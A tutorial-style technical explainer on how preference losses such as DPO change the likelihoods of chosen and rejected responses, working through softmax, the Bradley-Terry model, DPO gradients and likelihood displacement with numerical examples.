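# How preference losses change the likelihood of chosen and rejected responses

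## How a language model scores responses and learns from preference pairs

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between answers. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. A preference loss turns the comparison into a number that training tries to minimise. The number falls as the model's score for the better response (the chosen response) rises relative to its score for the other (the rejected response). In direct preference optimization, or DPO, the scores come from the probabilities that the model gives to the two responses. Such training often makes both responses less likely, and sometimes makes both more likely, even as the loss keeps falling.

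### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

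$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.49. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Changing one logit changes the sum, so it changes all four probabilities.

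Training uses the logarithms of these probabilities. The log-softmax computes them as the logit minus the logarithm of the sum. For the token "all", this is 1.2 − 2.01 = −0.81 (all logarithms here are natural). A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token. Lowering it by 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, and lowering it by 10 divides the probability by about 22,000.

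A model writes a response one token at a time, adding each token to the text before it computes the next set of logits. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_k$ is the response's $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Suppose the prompt is "So long and thanks for" and the response is "all the fish", with one token per word, and the second and third tokens have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.50.

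| Token | Text before it | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | So long and thanks for | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| the | So long and thanks for all | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| fish | So long and thanks for all the | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Whole response | | 0.17 | −1.79 |

Real responses are much longer, and each extra token lowers the sum further. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a log-probability of about −255, or a probability of roughly 1 in 10^111. Even a good answer can have a probability this low, because a long text can be worded in very many ways and the model spreads its probability over all of them.

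### Losses, gradients and supervised fine-tuning

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's output fits the training data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the loss at each position is the negative log-probability of the token that comes next in the text. If the next token is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If the model had given it 0.9, the loss would be 0.11.

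The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If one entry of the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, that parameter falls by 0.02, and this change alone lowers the loss by about 0.04. The arithmetic holds only for small steps. With too high a learning rate, as Tsvetkov (2022) warns in lecture slides on the subject, training overshoots; with too low a rate it takes too long. One set of parameters also serves every prompt and every response, so a step that improves the loss on one text generally shifts the probabilities of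 others.

After pretraining, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training with the same loss on prompts paired with good responses. The loss on each response is its negative log-probability, usually averaged over its tokens. It can fall only if the demonstrated response becomes more likely, whereas a preference loss can fall without the chosen response becoming more likely.

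### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser". In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example adapted from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. The prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response quotes a public health agency's description of the disease, and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing. Labels can come from paid annotators, from user votes on sites such as Reddit, or from another language model acting as judge. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. However, a pair records only which answer was preferred, so both may be excellent or both may be poor.

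A pair is on-policy when the model being trained wrote both responses ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model). Pairs from any other source, such as a different model or an existing dataset, are off-policy. Both kinds are common. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller, so their pairs were off-policy. An on-policy pair can also become less so during training, because after many updates the model might rarely write the responses it sampled before its first update.

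Before preference training starts, developers freeze a copy of the model, usually the one that came out of SFT. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss measures how far the trained model has moved from it. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the pairs. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference. In that case, fine-tuning has already raised the likelihood of the chosen responses before DPO begins.

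### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from an order, a training method needs some link between comparisons and scores. Nearly all preference training takes it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model gives each response a score $s$, and the probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

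Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives more than 0.99. The probability depends only on the lead, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of −7 and −9, and no number of comparisons between the two responses could distinguish these cases.

The model simplifies how people judge. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score: they drift during labelling, they depend on framing, and on complex questions they can be cyclic. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

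### Two ways of using it

The older approach trains a separate reward model. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that produces logits, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, a scalar reward $r(x, y)$ for the whole response. They then minimise

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over the pairs. When the two rewards are equal, this loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and climbs to 2.13 when it trails by 2. In a second stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. The reward is a free-standing number here. Training the reward model can move both scores up or down without changing the probability that the language model will write anything.

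DPO drops the separate reward model and applies the same kind of loss to the language model. For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the model under training gives to the chosen and the rejected response.
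- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the frozen reference model gives to the same two responses.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that developers fix in advance, typically between 0.01 and 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

Each of the two terms that start with $\beta$ is an implicit reward. Because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, this reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. The implicit rewards replace the Bradley-Terry scores, and Rafailov and colleagues derive them from the same reinforcement-learning problem that the older approach is meant to solve. The margin is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward, and DPO lowers its loss by increasing this margin.

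The short code listing in Lambert computes the loss from four numbers per pair: the summed log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, even where the model already gives the chosen response a much higher probability than the rejected one. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability gap between the two responses has to grow by 10 to produce a margin of 1. At $\beta = 0.01$ it has to grow by 100, which is why a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference.

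### What happens to the two likelihoods

The loss that Rafailov and colleagues propose implies only that an update raises the log-probability of the preferred response *relative* to the dispreferred one. They describe the update this way in one part of their paper, but elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the gradient "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions" and decreases that of the dispreferred ones. Jurafsky and Martin repeat the stronger claim in their textbook. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response −48, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. Three quite different trained models can then have the same loss.

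| Outcome | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −45 | −53 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Both rise | −35 | −43 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Both fall | −65 | −73 | 1 | 0.31 |

A model can predict preferences well in any of these ways. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a preference predictor. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than it was under the reference model. That accuracy can be perfect even when both responses lose probability.

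This also happens in real training runs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first pass through the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The average for the rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes over so few examples is extreme, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen to −280.5 by the hundredth pass.

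Researchers most often report that the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses fall together. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) cite six earlier works that observed this, and they call the fall in the chosen response's likelihood "likelihood displacement". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes it as a drift that can begin when training moves from SFT to DPO, so that DPO removes likelihood that SFT may have added. Both likelihoods can also rise. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tracked both log-probabilities on evaluation pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Both trended upwards in one run and downwards in another, and the margin grew in each. Within each run, they rose together at some updates and fell together at others.

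## How the loss pushes the two scores apart

The derivatives of a preference loss determine how gradient descent pushes the two scores. Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $m = s_w - s_l$ is the margin between them. Reward modeling and DPO both use the loss $L = -\log \sigma(m)$, but the scores are scalar rewards in a reward model and implicit rewards in DPO.

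### The slope of the pairwise loss

The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$. Dividing by $\sigma(m)$ and changing the sign gives the derivative of the loss, $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, which is the same as $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin rises one for one with the chosen score and falls one for one with the rejected score, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w} = -\sigma(s_l - s_w), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_l} = +\sigma(s_l - s_w)$$

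Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. Both pushes have size $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability the model assigns to the rejected response beating the chosen one.

| Margin | Loss | Size of each push |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

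The push is strong for misordered pairs and fades for well-separated ones. Some losses delay the fading. *APLOT* (2025), a method for training reward models, subtracts a required lead from the margin before applying the logistic function. With a required lead of 1, a pair whose margin is 2 still gets a push of 0.27 instead of 0.12. For badly misordered pairs, the push levels off just below 1. If an annotator has mislabelled a pair that the model scores correctly, training pushes against the correct order at close to full strength each time the pair comes up.

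If the two scores were themselves the parameters, one gradient step from equal scores with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the chosen score by 0.05 and lower the rejected score by 0.05, leaving their midpoint unchanged. In a language model, the scores depend on shared parameters, so the midpoint can also move.

### The DPO gradient

The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the DPO gradient. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, works through the remaining steps, which give for one pair

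$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m) \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big]$$

where $m$ is the margin in implicit reward. The formula has four parts:

- $\beta$ is the constant from the definition of the implicit reward. It also appears inside $m$.
- $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair, a number between 0 and 1 that equals the probability the implicit rewards give to the wrong ordering.
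- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the chosen gradient, the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the chosen response.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ is the rejected gradient, the same thing for the rejected response.

A step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the chosen gradient to the parameters and subtracts the same multiple of the rejected gradient. Rafailov and colleagues give the correct formula in the main text of the original paper, but in the appendix they swap the two rewards inside the logistic function, which would make the multiple grow as a pair became better ordered.

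### How the weight changes during training

Every pair starts with a margin of zero, so its loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and its weight at one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. The weights begin to differ once training changes the model. A response's log-ratio is the change in its log-probability from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one determines the weight as follows.

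| Difference in log-ratio | Margin in implicit reward | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | $\beta$ times weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| +20 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 2.13 |

A pair whose difference in log-ratio has moved 20 in the wrong direction thus has about seven times the weight of a pair that has moved 20 in the right one. Because the weight depends on the change from the reference model, it can be small while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −50, and training brings them to −70 and −60. The difference in log-ratio is now 20 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, but the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one.

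The weight also does not depend on how the model reached the margin. The three models in the previous section's example reached a margin of 1 in different ways, but for each of them the pair would have a weight of 0.27 at the next step.

$\beta$ appears both outside and inside the logistic function, so changing it rescales the whole gradient and also changes how sharply training distinguishes between pairs. At $\beta = 0.01$, the weights for differences of −20 and +20 are 0.55 and 0.45, so training treats the two pairs almost alike. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the pair at +20 has almost no effect on training. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proves that $\beta$ has the same two effects in a related loss, which compares average log-probabilities per token and has no reference model.

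The rescaling probably matters less in practice than the weights. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This division largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but it does not cancel the weights, because they differ from pair to pair and change during training.

### What happened without the weight

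Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight. That version, which they call unlikelihood, simply raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

They kept it as a baseline in an experiment on film review sentiment, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses there were mostly meaningless. The appendix shows two attempts to summarise a Reddit post. One starts with "girl" and the other with a fragment about an old woman, and both then repeat the word "when" dozens of times.

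Their explanation is that nothing limits how far training can lower a likelihood. The slope of this loss is constant, so a rejected response with a log-probability of −1,000 is pushed down as hard as one at −50. DPO's weight would have shrunk long before that point, provided the chosen response had not fallen as far.

Two printed samples illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is. The reference model enters the DPO gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removed the reference model. The result shows that the combination of making smaller updates on well-separated pairs and measuring progress against the reference model matters on harder tasks, but it can't separate the effects of the two.

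### Separate weights for the chosen and rejected gradients

DPO applies one multiplier to both gradients, but other losses need not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a general form that covers any loss computed from the two log-probabilities. Write $z_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $z_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. By the chain rule, the direction of a gradient-descent step is

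$$-\nabla_\theta L = d_w \nabla_\theta z_w - d_l \nabla_\theta z_l, \qquad d_w = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w}, \quad d_l = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_l}$$

Here $d_w$ is the chosen weight and $d_l$ is the rejected weight (Chen and colleagues call them incentive coefficients). With these signs, both weights are positive when a loss favours the chosen response and penalises the rejected one. At any point in training, the model and the pair determine the two gradients, and the loss determines only the weights that multiply them.

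For DPO the two weights are equal:

$$d_w = d_l = \beta \, \sigma(-m)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $d_w$ and $d_l$ both start at 0.05. In the version without the weight, both are always 1. In supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone, with the loss summed over its tokens, $d_w$ is 1 and $d_l$ is 0. Several other preference losses give $d_w$ and $d_l$ different values.

The chosen and rejected log-probabilities need not change by equal and opposite amounts, even when their gradients have equal weight. If the chosen gradient is much smaller than the rejected one, the same weight moves the parameters less in its direction. The two gradients can also point partly in the same direction, so that subtracting the rejected gradient cancels part of the effect of adding the chosen one.

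### What one pair leaves open

The loss pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal strength, so it does not push their average up or down. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. Accordingly, Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Adding a constant to two of a language model's log-probabilities multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. For example, one model might give the chosen response a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.1 and everything else 0.6, while another gives them 0.003, 0.001 and 0.996. The ratio of chosen to rejected is 3 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for models that minimise the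 DPO loss. If we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor for each prompt, and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, the resulting model also minimises the loss. The factor can be arbitrarily close to zero, but it cannot make the probabilities add up to more than one.

The model has this freedom because the data covers few of the possible responses. It can multiply the probabilities of the two responses in a pair by the same factor, as long as the probabilities of the other responses change to keep the total at one. It cannot do this for every possible response at once, because the total would change.

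The loss also doesn't determine the size of the margin when a pair has a single, fixed label. $-\log \sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches zero, so no finite margin is best. The loss reaches 0.1 at a margin of 2.3, 0.01 at 4.6, and 0.001 at 6.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, each of these tenfold reductions requires the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios to grow by about 23. Training slows as the weight shrinks, but it continues until developers stop it.

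In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, assuming that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Under these conditions, minimising the DPO loss sends the ratio of chosen to rejected probability to infinity in every pair, for any positive $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches this limit.

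The limit requires the rejected responses to reach zero probability, but the chosen ones need only stay above zero. A model can therefore satisfy it while putting nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is closer to practice than it looks, since many datasets have only one or a few labels per pair while models have billions of parameters. Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run, which made many passes over few pairs, fits this description.

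Mathematics problems have fixed labels because one answer is correct and the other is wrong. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that DPO is a poor fit for such data. Correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, so driving the incorrect one's probability towards zero can damage steps that the correct one also needs.

### When labels disagree

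A finite optimum appears as soon as the same comparison has mixed results. Suppose annotators compare responses A and B $n$ times and prefer A in $k$ of them. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write the DPO loss with such win counts. For this one pair of responses, with $m$ now standing for A's implicit reward minus B's, the loss and its derivative are

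$$L = -k \log \sigma(m) - (n-k) \log \sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = n\,\sigma(m) - k$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(m) = k/n$, that is, when the model's predicted probability that A wins equals the fraction of comparisons A won. If A wins three comparisons out of four, the margin that minimizes the loss is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, this corresponds to a difference of about 11 between the two responses' log-ratios.

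*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, shows that swapping the labels of a pair multiplies its gradient by $-e^{m}$, where $m$ is the difference in reward before the swap. At a margin of $\ln 3$, each label that favours B pushes the margin down three times as hard as each label that favours A pushes it up, so three labels for A balance one for B. Even if only one label in a hundred favours B, the margin stops growing at about 4.6.

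### The condition for a whole dataset

In a larger dataset a response may face many opponents, beating some and losing to others. Kim and colleagues compare two averages for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, both taken over the opponents $y'$ that the data pairs with it:

$$P_w(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big], \qquad P_{w,\theta}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y) - \hat r_\theta(x, y')\big)\big]$$

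The first is the response's true winning probability. The second is the winning probability that the current model implies, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. According to their theorem, one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the likelihood of $y$ if the true winning probability is higher than the implied one, and lowers it if it is lower. If the two are equal, or if $y$ never appears in the data, the likelihood stays the same. The change in implicit reward is proportional to

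$$\alpha \; p(x, y) \; \big(P_w - P_{w,\theta}\big) \left(\frac{\partial \hat r_\theta(x, y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $p(x, y)$ measures how often the prompt and the response turn up together. The last factor is the sensitivity of the response's own reward to the parameters. A second theorem gives the same condition for a finite dataset, with the share of comparisons that $y$ actually won in place of its true winning probability.

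At the start of training, every margin is zero, so the model gives every response a 50% chance of winning. The condition then predicts that responses with more wins than losses will become more likely. Later in training, it can predict that a response that usually wins will become less likely. Suppose A meets B and C equally often and beats B in 90% of comparisons and C in 30%, so it wins 60% overall. If the model now predicts that A wins 95% of the time against B and 45% against C, its predicted overall win rate for A is 70%. The next step should make A less likely, because earlier steps raised its likelihood too far.

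When every response appears in only one pair with one label, the chosen likelihood should rise at every step, because the chosen response has won all its comparisons and the model always implies a winning probability below 1. In training runs, the chosen likelihood often falls instead, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in those runs.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward. The finite-dataset version does without this, since it uses the observed wins.
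- Training takes a single step on the full loss, small enough for terms in $\alpha^2$ to be negligible.
- The change in a response's score depends only on the derivative of that same score. Updates meant for one response have no effect on any other.

The theorem depends mainly on the last assumption, which language models cannot satisfy exactly. If a step raised the chosen probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.1, the other responses would have to drop from 0.6 to 0.5 in total, but in the theorem they do not change. Shared parameters create further links between responses.

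Gopalan and colleagues give a small example where such a link reverses the outcome. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. A single parameter $\theta$ controls all three probabilities, which are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third.

The second response wins 73% of its comparisons with the first and 88% of those with the third, so by Kim and colleagues' condition, its probability should rise. However, nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, and the model can raise its probability above the third's only by increasing $\theta$, which lowers the second's. With $\beta$ at 1 and the other comparisons too few to matter, training converges to $\theta = 1$, where the three probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.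 The second response, which is the best of the three, has lost almost three quarters of its probability, although all the labels came from the true rewards.

Kim and colleagues looked for similar effects in a language model, using 64 prompts with responses from GPT-4o. Each prompt had a chosen response, a rejected one, an unrelated one and a close paraphrase of the chosen one. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while the unrelated one barely moved. The paraphrase also became more likely, even though it was not in the training pair and the theorem predicts no change for it.

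They then took one step on all the pairs together, and many of the chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to updates for some responses affecting others with related meanings. The comparison is suggestive, but the two steps also differed in size. The joint step summed the gradients of all the pairs and kept the same learning rate, so the neglected terms in $\alpha^2$ could have contributed to the result.

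## How the softmax turns the push into changes of probability

A preference loss pushes on the log-probability of each whole response, and therefore on the log-probability of each token in it. Because of the softmax, a push on one token also changes the probabilities of all the other tokens at that position, including tokens that appear in neither response.

The effect is easiest to see if we treat the logits as free parameters, as all the derivations below do. Suppose the model stores a separate list of logits for every context (the prompt and the tokens so far), and gradient descent can change each logit independently. A real network computes its logits from shared parameters, so a step at one context also changes the logits at others, but it still converts logits to probabilities with the same softmax.

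### The log-softmax gradient

For token $k$, the log-softmax is

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising $z_k$ increases the first term one for one, but it also increases the sum, so the derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $1 - p_k$. Raising any other logit $z_i$ only increases the sum, and the derivative is $-p_i$. Written for all the logits at once,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z} = \mathbf{1}_k - p$$

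where $\mathbf{1}_k$ is the one-hot vector of token $k$, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, and $p$ is the list of current probabilities. In the earlier four-word example, where "all" had a probability of 0.44, the gradient for "all" is 0.56, −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08, which sums to zero.

This gradient is smaller the more likely the token already is. The absolute values of its entries add up to $2(1 - p_k)$ (*GAW-PO*, 2026), which is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 1.98 for one with a probability of 0.01. An upward push therefore weakens as the token's probability rises, while a downward push grows toward its maximum as the probability falls. Within a chosen response, a few improbable tokens can supply most of the gradient.

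A change in the logits still has to be converted into a change in log-probability. For small steps,

$$\Delta \log p_i = \Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \, \Delta z_j$$

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit changes by more than this average. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) write a training step as a product of three factors: the push of the loss on the logits, a matrix describing how shared parameters spread that push, and the softmax conversion above. With free logits, the matrix drops out.

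### Two responses that differ in one token

Suppose the prompt asks about the weather, the chosen response is "The sky is blue" and the rejected response is "The sky is green", with one token per word. DPO adds the chosen gradient and subtracts the rejected gradient with the same weight. For "The", "sky" and "is", the two responses have the same token after the same context, so the gradients are identical and cancel completely. At the last word they differ:

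$$(\mathbf{1}_w - p) - (\mathbf{1}_l - p) = \mathbf{1}_w - \mathbf{1}_l$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ now stand for the tokens "blue" and "green". Both gradients contain the same list $p$, which comes from the normalising sum and cancels in their difference, so only two logits change. The logit of "blue" rises by $c$ and the logit of "green" falls by $c$, where $c$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, the weight from the DPO gradient.

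The weighted average change in the logits is $c(p_w - p_l)$. Subtracting it from each token's own change gives

$$\Delta \log p_w = c\,(1 - p_w + p_l), \qquad \Delta \log p_l = -c\,(1 + p_w - p_l), \qquad \Delta \log p_j = -c\,(p_w - p_l)$$

where $j$ is any other token. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, "green" 0.1, "clear" 0.3 and "grey" 0.1. For a small step, the change in a probability is the probability times the change in its logarithm.

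| Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue (chosen) | 0.5 | +c | +0.6c | +0.30c |
| green (rejected) | 0.1 | −c | −1.4c | −0.14c |
| clear | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4c | −0.12c |
| grey | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4c | −0.04c |

The changes in probability sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. More than half of the probability "blue" gains comes from "clear" and "grey", which appear in neither response.

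The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $2c$ whatever the probabilities are, but here the rejected token's log-probability falls by more than twice as much as the chosen token's rises. If "blue" instead starts at 0.1 and "green" at 0.5, the chosen token's log-probability rises by $1.4c$, the rejected token's falls by $0.6c$, and "clear" and "grey" both become more likely. The average of the two log-probabilities changes by $-c(p_w - p_l)$, so it falls when the chosen token is more likely than the rejected one and rises when it is less likely.

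For any starting probabilities, the chosen token becomes more likely, because $1 - p_w + p_l$ is always positive, and the rejected token becomes less likely. The probabilities of all the other tokens change by the same factor, so their ratios to one another stay the same.

### After the responses diverge

Most pairs differ in more than one token. Suppose the chosen response is "It is sunny" and the rejected response is "The sky is green". The first word of each follows the same prompt, so the normalising terms cancel as before. From the second word on, the contexts differ. The model predicts "sunny" after "It is" and "green" after "The sky is", so the logits and probabilities differ and the normalising terms no longer cancel. The step adds $c(\mathbf{1}_k - p)$ to the logits at the chosen response's contexts and subtracts the corresponding term at the rejected response's contexts.

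Both responses contain "is", but it follows "It" in one and "The sky" in the other, so the step raises the probability of "is" in one context and lowers it in the other.

With free logits, a small step would still make the chosen response more likely, because each of its tokens receives either no push or an upward one, and the downward pushes act on contexts that the chosen response never visits. The softmax alone therefore cannot explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. That requires shared parameters, which carry the push from the rejected response's contexts over to other contexts. The softmax does determine how a downward push on one token changes the probabilities of the other tokens in the same context.

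### What a downward push does on its own

In a context that only the rejected response reaches, the step subtracts $c(\mathbf{1}_l - p)$ from the logits, so the rejected token's logit falls by $c(1 - p_l)$ and the logit of every other token $j$ rises by $c\,p_j$. The other tokens that were already likely get the largest increases.

Let $S = \sum_k p_k^2$ be the sum of the squared probabilities, including the rejected token's. The weighted average change in the logits is $c(S - p_l)$, which gives

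$$\Delta \log p_j = c\,\big(p_j - (S - p_l)\big), \qquad \Delta \log p_l = -c\,(1 + S - 2p_l)$$

Another token $j$ gains probability only if $p_j$ exceeds $S - p_l$. Suppose that after "The sky is" the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, "clear" 0.2, "grey" 0.09 and the rejected token "green" 0.01. Then $S$ is 0.538, and the threshold $S - p_l$ is 0.528.

| Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
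|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.70 | +0.70c | +0.17c | +0.120c |
| clear | 0.20 | +0.20c | −0.33c | −0.066c |
| grey | 0.09 | +0.09c | −0.44c | −0.039c |
| green (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99c | −1.52c | −0.015c |

Only "blue" becomes more likely. The logits of "clear" and "grey" rise too, but by less than the average, so both words become less likely. About seven eighths of the probability that "blue" gains comes from these two words, and the rest comes from the rejected token.

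Repeating the step makes the pattern easier to see. With $c$ fixed at 1, a deliberately large value, three steps raise "blue" from 0.70 to 0.95 and lower "clear" from 0.20 to 0.04, "grey" from 0.09 to 0.01, and "green" from 0.01 to 0.00006. The distribution has lost most of its variety, even though the rejected token started with a probability of only 0.01.

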